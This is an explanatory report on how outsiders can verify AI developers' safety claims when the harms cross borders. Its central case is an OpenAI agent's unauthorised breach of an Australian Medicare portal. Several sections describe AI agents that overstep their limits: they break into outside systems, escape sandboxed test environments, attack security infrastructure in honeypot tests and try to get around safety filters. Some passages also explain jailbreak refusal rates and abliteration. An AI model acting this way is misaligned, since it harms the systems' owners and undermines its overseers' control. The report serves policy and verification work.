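# Third-party verification of AI developers' safety claims when the effects cross borders

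## What does it mean to verify a developer's safety claim, and why do borders matter?

Third-party verification of an AI safety claim means that someone other than the developer checks whether the claim is true. Financial auditors and product-testing laboratories do similar work in older industries, but the standards for verifying AI claims are still forming. Verification is harder when the people who would be harmed by a mistake live in another country, because their own government usually cannot order an inspection or stop a release.

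Verifying safety claims across borders involves four parties. The developer is the company or laboratory that builds a model and makes claims about its safety. Most examples below come from two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The verifier is any other body that checks those claims, such as the non-profit METR, a commercial auditor, or a public body like the UK's AI Security Institute. The home state is the state with jurisdiction over the developer. An affected state is any other state whose people or computers the model may harm.

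The systems at issue are mostly dual-use, meaning that the same ability can help or harm. Finding an unknown flaw in a widely used program is the first step towards either repairing it or breaking in through it. OpenAI argues that capable models should help defenders find such flaws before attackers do, and acknowledged in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that the same progress brings new dual-use risks. In biology, a model that helps a laboratory understand a pathogen well enough to treat the disease may also help someone who wants to turn the pathogen into a weapon. Developers therefore tend to keep the ability and add a safeguard: they train the model to refuse some requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or limit who may use it.

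### Evaluation, verification and audit

"Evaluation", "verification" and "audit" name different activities, though people often use the words interchangeably. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or the organisation that runs it. Verification is confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in a training run. An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party. The paper proposes audits of leading AI developers that combine verification with evaluation against relevant standards and rely on deep, secure access to non-public information. The conclusion of such an audit can carry an assurance level, which indicates how much confidence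 it deserves.

An evaluation can measure what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards prevent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a 1 September post about its model Astra, includes all three. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Other tests, called "honeypots", give a model the chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted this in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra attempted it in none. A third set of tests measured how often Astra refuses forbidden cyber requests.

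OpenAI chose the tasks, ran the tests and published the scores, so this is not yet third-party verification. A verifier would try to check whether the sentence about the honeypots is true by rerunning the tests or reading the transcripts. Even after confirming a score, the verifier may have no good reason to accept the safety claim that the developer bases on it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure such results reveal much outside the specific settings of the test.

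Some verification doesn't involve testing a model. For example, a verifier can check whether a training run stopped on a given day by looking at computer logs and asking the people who were there.

### Five kinds of safety claim

In this report, a safety claim is a statement that somebody could check, so "We take safety seriously" does not count. Safety claims concern a model's capabilities, its safeguards, the security around it, the developer's procedures, or an incident, and each kind requires different evidence.

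OpenAI's statement that Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity is a capability claim. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or an authority says stronger measures are necessary. Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets when given only a high-level goal. The claim about Astra would be in doubt if outside experts with the same access could not reproduce its attacks on a hardened browser and operating system.

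Verifiers would need to be sure they were examining the same system. The published exploit results are for Astra with access to Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work, rather than for the default configuration. OpenAI also distrusted the perfect ExploitBench score because the training data might have included the problems, so it built a new set of 20 more recently disclosed flaws.

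A foreign government will usually care more about claims that a model *cannot* do something. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's June 2026 system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests and risks) for the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, contains an important claim of this kind. Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, a level it calls CB-1, but judges that it falls short of CB-2, which concerns novel ones. It calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". To test the judgment, a controlled study could have specialists use the model, with its safeguards off, to attempt harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps. If they got far enough to meet Anthropic's criteria for CB-2, the study would show that the judgment was false. A study that found no such help would be less conclusive, because the testers might have failed to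 draw out the ability.

Safeguard claims are easier to quantify. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to bypass its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A clearly lower refusal rate on the same requests would disprove the 91.5% figure. A new jailbreak from outside the test set would not, but it could disprove the broader claim in the same post that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. If the figure is accurate, the model itself fails to refuse about one in twelve of the test requests, and OpenAI relies on further filters and monitoring to catch what the model does not refuse.

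Security claims concern theft of the model by outsiders and, increasingly, escape by the model itself. After its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI said it had hardened its training infrastructure, including isolation and network controls. The claim would be weakened if a forbidden outbound connection occurred after that date, or if hired testers got out of the training environment in an exercise. The network records that would show such a connection are on OpenAI's own machines, and the testers would need OpenAI's permission.

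One example of a procedure claim is OpenAI's statement that it paused certain frontier training for two weeks and restarted a large training run on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place. Records of which chips ran which jobs could refute it, as could an approval dated after the restart. But because the statement covers only "certain" training, an outsider who finds training activity during the pause cannot tell whether it contradicts the statement unless OpenAI lists the runs it paused. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found similarly vague wording across the industry in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve companies' published safety policies on 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" applied even to decisions as large as pausing development. They concluded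 that such vague commitments make it hard to determine whether a company has kept them.

Incident claims are about what happened and why. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributed the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. OpenAI has also stated that Astra had no part in it. Logs that tie each action to a particular model could disprove either statement. OpenAI's third statement is that the safeguards it then used on its public products would have prevented the breach. Because that statement is about something that did not happen, only a reconstruction could test it.

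In updates to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) named METR, Redwood Research and the security firm CrowdStrike as outside organisations helping to check its understanding of events. But it asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it had missed several warning signs before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A review of only that week in July could not establish whether OpenAI's account of the earlier weeks was complete.

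### How the effects cross borders

In November 2026 the leaders of nine countries and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published. They agreed that the development, deployment and impact of the most capable models cross national borders. Neither the United States nor China signed. The declaration does not explain how these effects cross borders, but they do so in at least three ways, which place different demands on a verifier.

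The most familiar cross-border harm is misuse by people abroad. A person in one country can use a model running in a second country to attack a hospital or bank in a third. The developer's safeguards are the main obstacle to such an attack, so the affected state has a direct interest in whether the developer's claims about them are true.

The second route doesn't require a malicious user. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line, can reach foreign computers on their own. OpenAI now treats unauthorised action by the model as a separate path to severe cyber harm, alongside malicious use. Anthropic has had similar trouble. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Claude models got out of test environments that should have had no internet connection and entered the real systems of outside organisations.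 The Greek outlet Enikos, relaying a Politico report, says in *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* that the systems models have entered during testing include an Australian government website. The next section covers the breach of the Medicare portal.

On the third route, harm spreads through something that countries share, so it can reach a state that never comes into contact with the model. While OpenAI was testing Astra on flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI says it is disclosing them to the software's maintainers. Until users receive a fix, such a flaw exposes every country where people run the program.

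Cryptography raises the same problem on a larger scale. In December 2026 the US government repeated its assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies in that field "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Other governments rely on much of the same cryptography, so they have their own reasons to want that assessment checked. Infectious diseases can spread even between countries that share no software. If a model helped somebody make a pathogen, the outbreak could reach countries that had banned the model.

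### Harm before release

Verifying an AI model's safety in the weeks before its launch can be too late. The July breach happened during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, with safeguards deliberately reduced, and the model most responsible was not on sale. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that monitoring of the model's internal use had caught occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately.

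Developers accept in their own rules that a model may need safeguards before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a Critical threshold, regardless of release plans. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) discusses strengthening monitoring and containment at all stages of training. The companies that signed the Paris Declaration committed to mechanisms for shutting down a model during training and internal use, as well as after release.

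This case is the most uncomfortable for an affected state because the state has no launch date to prepare for and no public product to test, and it may not know that the model exists until something has gone wrong.

### What a developer can still correct after release

Developers release models in three main forms. A hosted model stays on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and users send it requests. A restricted-access model is hosted the same way, but only a short list of approved users can use it. For a model with downloadable weights, the developer publishes the numbers, learned in training, that determine the model's behaviour, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy.

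The US government showed what a host country can do when, on 12 June 2026, it applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The two sides disagreed about the underlying safeguard claim. The government was concerned about a possible jailbreak of Fable 5's cyber restrictions. Anthropic called the issue narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

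Anthropic then built a new classifier, a separate program that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but causes more false alarms, according to ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only for selected US organisations, with the government's approval, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

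The host of a model can repair a safeguard, limit who can use the model or withdraw it altogether, but it cannot recall an attack tool that a user has already made with it. Restricting access means fewer people could make such a tool, and a smaller group is easier to monitor. But restricting access can also leave defenders in other countries without the model they need to find flaws in their systems before attackers do.

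A developer loses most of these options once people can download a model's weights. It can publish a better version and ask people to switch, but the old copies keep working. Filters on the developer's servers do not apply to downloaded copies, and users can remove the refusals that training added. This practice is known as abliteration, and the Paris signatories acknowledged its risks. A hosted model would be in much the same position if thieves copied its weights, which is one reason security claims matter abroad.

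One advantage of open release for verification is that an affected state can download the model and test it without anyone's permission. But the state still can't see how the developer trained the model, and if the results are bad, by then nobody can shut the model down.

### Who holds the evidence and who holds the power

The affected state is in an even weaker position with the most capable closed models, because the developer has the logs, the transcripts, the version of the model without safeguards and the staff who made the decisions. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders bear risks they can do little to scrutinise or contest. Developers who grant deeper access usually do so through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

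The developer's home state holds most of the legal power over it, and may have its own reasons for using that power or not. The American approach at the end of 2026 relies on a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies, which agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, CNA reported. The reported terms give foreign governments no right to see the auditor's findings, even if the auditor is rigorous.

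Britain has gone further than most countries in trying to obtain its own evidence. Its AI Security Institute has usually tested new models before release, on a voluntary basis, and it tested Astra. But in September 2026, according to Politico reporting cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the White House asked both companies to withhold their newest models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed the request when ITPro published. A senior US official explained it by saying "they're American companies", and Enikos adds that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were safe before allies received the models. That is a reasonable aim for a home state, but it means allies must wait to make their own systems safe. Earlier that month, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access.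 The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that, by Anthropic's account, no organisation outside the United States had the model.

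## What happened when Australia had to check OpenAI's account of a breach?

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing internally broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Services Australia, the federal agency responsible for Medicare, did not notice the breach and learned of it from OpenAI about twelve weeks later. It was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*. The damage seems to have been small and OpenAI offered to help, so Australia was checking the company's account under fairly easy conditions.

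### From the breach to the announcement

The agent ran on an experimental model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI had asked it to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had difficulty finding the figure and took actions OpenAI had not authorised, according to the company's statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). It got past the portal's restrictions and retrieved non-public files.

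This happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, so both dates appear in press reports. The time comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request.

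OpenAI started reviewing its earlier training and testing after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. By 12 August its security team had documented the Medicare incident internally, and on 10 September it emailed Services Australia. So OpenAI took roughly eight weeks to find the breach and another four to report it. The company attributed the delay in reporting to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A legal reporting deadline would have shortened only the last four weeks.

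On 1 September, during those four weeks, deputy prime minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who did not mention the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that Altman had not known about it, although others in the company had, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.

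OpenAI's email went to an inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public. Services Australia's staff checked it once a day and began work on the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. On 15 September they confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email. OpenAI had offered in the email to brief Services Australia and supply evidence, but Services Australia did not ask for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relays The Guardian's reporting.

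Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 24 September. He said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that its way of notifying the government was unacceptable. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, citing the broadcaster ABC, reports that an assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, said incident notices must be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's had failed on these counts. The criticism seems fair, but the government also lost twelve days before asking for the evidence on offer. A reporting requirement will not do much good unless the notice reaches somebody who is on duty and knows whom to tell.

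The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two, according to Fortune (2026). If Australia had had the 15-day rule, and the period had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, before Marles met Altman. By 7 September OpenAI had reported to the European Commission another incident, in which its agents hijacked a German wiki. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

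### OpenAI's claims and who could check them

OpenAI made its main factual claims in the email, in its 28 September post *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and at the inquiry's hearing on 6 October. No independent check of these claims appears to be public. The last column below gives the closest thing to an independent check.

| OpenAI's claim | Who could check it, and with what | Nearest thing to a published check |
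| --- | --- | --- |
| Its review found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records | Services Australia and the Signals Directorate, using the portal's server logs and a map of its connections to other systems | Officials' statement that the portal is separate from systems that hold individual claims |
| The agent retrieved credentials, internal files and aggregate statistics, and wrote files | Services Australia, using server logs and the files; OpenAI's transcripts would show what the agent did next | None |
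| At three other agencies, its agents accessed no records about individuals | Each agency, using its own web and database logs | Marles's statement that the agents accessed only public information |
| The agent was working on a research question, and OpenAI did not intend the breach | Anyone whom OpenAI gave the task instructions, the transcript and the record of which model ran | None |
| OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August | Anyone whom OpenAI gave its review records and staff messages | None |
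| It has found no further incidents involving Australian websites | OpenAI, using its training and testing logs; Australian agencies, in part, using their own | None |
| Its current monitoring would have caught the agent | Anyone able to replay the June activity through that monitoring | None |

Australia was best placed to check the claim about patient records, because much of the evidence is on Australian computers. Officials also had their own reason to believe it. They said the portal contains only aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that handle personal information, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The Signals Directorate helped with a forensic investigation. If its findings were public, they could show whether the logs from June were complete. If the agency had overwritten any of those logs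 by September, OpenAI's transcripts would be the main record of what the agent did.

Those findings matter because OpenAI's account of the credentials changed. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information "or credentials". In its post of 28 September, it said the model had retrieved credentials. OpenAI may have learned more in between, or it may have meant different things by the word. Either way, its first assurance about credentials did not hold up, and it had made that assurance in the same sentence as the one about patients. The retrieved credentials also weaken the argument from the portal's isolation, since a password or key taken from one system may open another. Services Australia would need to establish what these credentials opened and whether anybody had used them.

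The company's and the government's accounts differ most over the other three agencies. On 24 September Marles said that the agents' contact with them appeared to be "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI's statement four days later was less reassuring:

- At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, the model received configuration details and operational logs as well as website metadata.
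- At the Victorian health department, agents retrieved reporting configuration and aggregate survey results. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this should have been accessible.
- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried to bypass access controls and failed. The material they downloaded appears to have been public.

OpenAI's account of the breach made OpenAI look worse than the government's account did. Marles spoke early, probably with less information. But a government also has reasons to play down a breach of its own systems, so its assurance that little happened is not an independent check either. Even the number of sites is uncertain. OpenAI's statement covers four agencies, while Information Age reported after the hearing that OpenAI had confirmed access to data within at least five government websites.

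Australia has no logs of its own that show what OpenAI meant the agent to do or when its staff found out, so it had to rely on OpenAI's statements and testimony. One episode suggests that testimony can be unreliable without records to check it against. An MP asked Kwon whether OpenAI had used AI to write the email to Services Australia. Kwon said he did not think so and offered to check. According to *Culmea ironiei*, from the Romanian outlet Antena 3, Guardian Australia reported days later that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI for parts of the email. The report relied on an unnamed source, who said that people had reviewed the final text. The question was minor, but Kwon, a senior executive who had flown in to testify about the incident, could not answer it reliably from memory.

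Parliament had trouble getting executives to attend. A Senate committee asked Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to appear on 1 October. Both companies said the notice was too short, according to CNA's *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1*. Altman also declined to appear before the separate joint committee on AI on 6 October and sent Kwon instead. The documents tabled in November came from the government's side, and OpenAI has published no comparable set of its internal messages.

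### Fifty petabytes of logs

At the hearing, Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email. Services Australia's cyber security centre operates around the clock, but it missed the agent's visit. This matters more for other countries than anything OpenAI said about the portal itself, because other organisations may have missed similar visits and would have to rely mainly on OpenAI to find them.

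OpenAI said publicly in early October that its AI models were helping it review about 50 petabytes of data for incidents of misalignment, in which an AI system does things its users did not intend. The work used around 7,000 dedicated AI chips and cost more than US$500,000 a day. By the hearing, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of cyber security incidents involving its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025.

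Australia has no practical way to repeat this search. Even if OpenAI handed over the data, few governments could process that much. A clean result also means little unless one knows how often the search misses incidents, particularly when AI models do much of the searching. A verifier could estimate this without reading everything, either by planting records of known incidents among the logs and counting how many the review finds, or by having people closely read a random sample of runs.

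The organisations that OpenAI has already notified may also have server logs that OpenAI does not control. A verifier could compare OpenAI's notices with those logs to learn how often the company's first account was accurate, which would help a government decide how much to trust the next one. The comparison would not reveal incidents that OpenAI had missed, so an agency that has received no notice still could not conclude that no AI agent got into its systems.

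Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the hearing that the company had looked for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none. He also said Anthropic would notify the authorities within days if it did find any. Here too, Australia has no independent way to confirm how thoroughly the company looked.

Both companies said they would welcome a legal duty to report such incidents, and acknowledged that for now they decide whether to report them. Kwon said OpenAI had been trying to devise a standard for itself and that a law could supply one. He also said the company had learned that it is better to notify people early, with partial information. Early notices will sometimes be wrong, as the one about credentials apparently was, so a reporting rule should probably require companies to correct their notices as well as send them quickly. Otherwise governments may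 push companies back towards waiting until they are sure.

### The committee's advice and the planned regulator

When the breach became known, Australia had two new AI bodies but little power over developers. The AI Safety Institute monitors and tests new models, and the Office of AI, created in July 2026, oversees the design of national standards. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, said the country had "no federal oversight of AI models", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026).

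On 12 October the joint committee sent Albanese its early advice, which Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) summarises. The committee recommended that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. This addresses the problem of evidence held abroad more directly than a reporting deadline does. An expert inside OpenAI who had seen the security team's record could have read the transcript instead of a summary and told the Australian government in August. The expert could not have helped in June or July, when OpenAI had not yet found the breach.

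The committee also suggested that Australia require companies that want to train models there to give its security agencies early access to new ones. Australia has some bargaining power because OpenAI and Anthropic were both waiting for clearance of large data centres where they had agreed to be the main customers. A smaller or poorer affected state might have nothing similar to offer.

The government had meanwhile ordered a "rapid review" by its own agencies. On 10 November it published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It has not published the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. There may be good reasons to withhold details of government networks, but without the full report, readers in Australia and elsewhere can't see what the review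 found about OpenAI's claims.

Press reports differ on whether AI companies will have to report incidents. CNA reported that Australia will make it mandatory for them to report immediately when their models go rogue, and quoted Albanese as saying that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting". Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, relaying the BBC, also describes a recommendation for mandatory reporting within set times. But the review asked the government only to *consider* such a duty, according to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, which relays The Guardian. These reports could both be right if ministers accepted a recommendation to consider the duty and announced at the same time that they intend to impose it. Until parliament passes a law, mandatory reporting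 is best treated as a stated plan. The deadline is also unclear, though Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies that meet it can expect some protection from penalties.

The recommendation on criminal law is also tentative. It is for agencies to "consider options", including penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and a new offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. Whether OpenAI broke existing law remains untested. Head Topics reports that the agent broke no current law, but Albanese did not answer directly when journalists asked him about it. The Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation, so they had not examined OpenAI's account of what the agent did and why.

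The main measure in the announcement was a new AI safety regulator, which would have the power to impose significant penalties on companies that breach safety and security obligations, refuse independent checks of their models, or fail to notify the government rapidly of incidents. Developers would also have to publish their safety plans (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). The government expected to give further details of its national AI standards by the end of 2026 and introduce them to parliament in 2027.

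Under the plan, the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments of models. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the assessors would come from and how anyone would know they were capable. It wants the government to set clear capability requirements for people who test high-risk models and for people who investigate serious incidents.

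## How can outsiders test what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold?

Australia's planned regulator would need assessors who can run evaluations. Some evaluations are little more than a quiz with an answer key. Evaluations of dangerous abilities are closer to experiments. The testers give a model a task that stands in for some harm, let it work with real tools, sometimes for more than a day, and count how often it succeeds. The choices they make before the first run heavily affect what a foreign government can learn from the count.

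### From a claim to a score

Nobody can test a developer's claim that its model cannot carry out a cyberattack on its own until someone defines what counts as an attack, the target and the starting point. One testable version is that the model, given access to a small company's network but no password, cannot take control of the network without human help.

The testers then need a stand-in for the harmful outcome that they can observe without hurting anyone. In one recent test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated a company network and counted an attack as successful if the model recovered a scrambled copy of an administrator's password. A biology study may ask people to produce a harmless virus by methods that would also work for a dangerous one. Such stand-ins make scoring easier, but they leave things out. For example, the model AISI tested did not have to hide from a security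 team, because the simulated company had none.

A score such as "22 steps out of 32" also means little without a human comparison, in this case that an expert would need about 20 hours for the whole task. The human figure is often less reliable than the model's. AISI has timed experts on over a third of the short, self-contained cyber tasks it uses to track progress, and relies on experts' estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It has only a few timings for the six longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

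Next, the testers try to get the model's best performance, a step researchers call elicitation. They switch off refusals, supply suitable tools and allow plenty of attempts. They also need to allow enough tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of hard problems. On the five sets outside cybersecurity, they allowed token budgets 10 to 1,000 times larger than usual. Scores rose substantially on several sets, including those in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics, and newer models usually reached higher scores at the large budgets. A test with a small, fixed token budget may therefore understate a new model's ability by more than it understated the old one's.

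Scoring requires judgment, because evaluators must decide what to do when a model finds the answer key or exploits a bug in the test. The published result should give the number of runs, a range of uncertainty, the token budget and the state of the safeguards. Without these, a government cannot tell whether a model scored low because it lacks the capability or because the test was too weak to reveal it.

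One genuine success shows that the model has an ability, at least under the test's conditions. A failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because it may instead have run out of tokens, lacked a tool, refused, or got stuck on something irrelevant. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, failed AISI's "Cooling Tower" test, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first. By May a newer version of the model had completed the test in 3 of 10 attempts.

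Failures can still be informative if the testers tried hard, and are most persuasive when they kept raising the budget until the score stopped improving. McFadyen and colleagues point out that if the score was still rising when the budget ran out, the test measured only part of what the model could achieve.

### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI's best-known cyber test is "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small company's network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. In April, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit.

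A model that succeeds in three of ten runs has an observed success rate of 30%, but ten runs are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The exact 95% interval for the true rate is about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were below 7%, the model would succeed three or more times in ten less than 2.5% of the time, and if it were above 65%, three or fewer successes would be just as rare.

In May the newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The interval for the newer version's success rate is about 26% to 88%, which overlaps so much with the older version's interval that these counts alone do not show an improvement. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, where the older one had failed, is better evidence of improvement.

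A foreign government could conclude from these results that the model can take over a small, weakly defended network once somebody has given it access. The government doesn't need a precise success rate to be worried, because even at 7% per attempt, an attacker who could try ten similar networks would have about an even chance of taking over at least one. The finding should also apply fairly well to other countries, since nothing in AISI's description makes the simulated network specific to Britain. But the government could not conclude that the model would succeed against a well-defended ministry or bank, because the simulation had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

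AISI then built harder tests. On 1 December 2026, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest so far, Zero Energy, the network with the administrator's password. It has stronger security and no route that the designers deliberately left open. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

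Twelve out of twelve gives a 95% interval from about 74% to 100%, so a small sample can be quite informative when every run ends the same way. But the interval accounts only for random variation between runs, not for mistakes in the test itself. AISI had misconfigured the router, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. The result is therefore evidence of what the models can do from inside a network, but much weaker evidence that they could have broken in.

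The UK's National Cyber Security Centre sensibly cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but still told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Another country's government could give the same advice without waiting to learn how well the models perform against a real security team.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

A common worry about biological weapons is that AI could help people with little training do laboratory work that used to require experts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in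 a fully equipped laboratory, where nobody taught them the techniques. The people assessing the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The main outcome was whether participants completed all three of these tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus commonly used to deliver genes. Together, the tasks resemble the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three.

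The trial had too few successes to rule out that AI helps. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. AI access could therefore have cut the success rate from the internet group's 6.6% to about a quarter of that, or raised it to about 17%. The researchers had planned for success rates of roughly 19% and 40%, but the work was much harder than they expected. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

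Other results leaned towards a modest benefit from AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial because the main one had little statistical power, so it deserves less weight than a planned result. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

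Results depend heavily on the choice of task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems at a computer and found that access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A government that saw only this study might think AI had already removed the need for expertise, while one that saw only the laboratory trial might think AI had changed nothing. The two results are compatible if much of the difficulty lies in handling cells and equipment, or if novices struggle to notice when a model is wrong. Hong and colleagues found signs that novices do struggle with this, as models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and materials.

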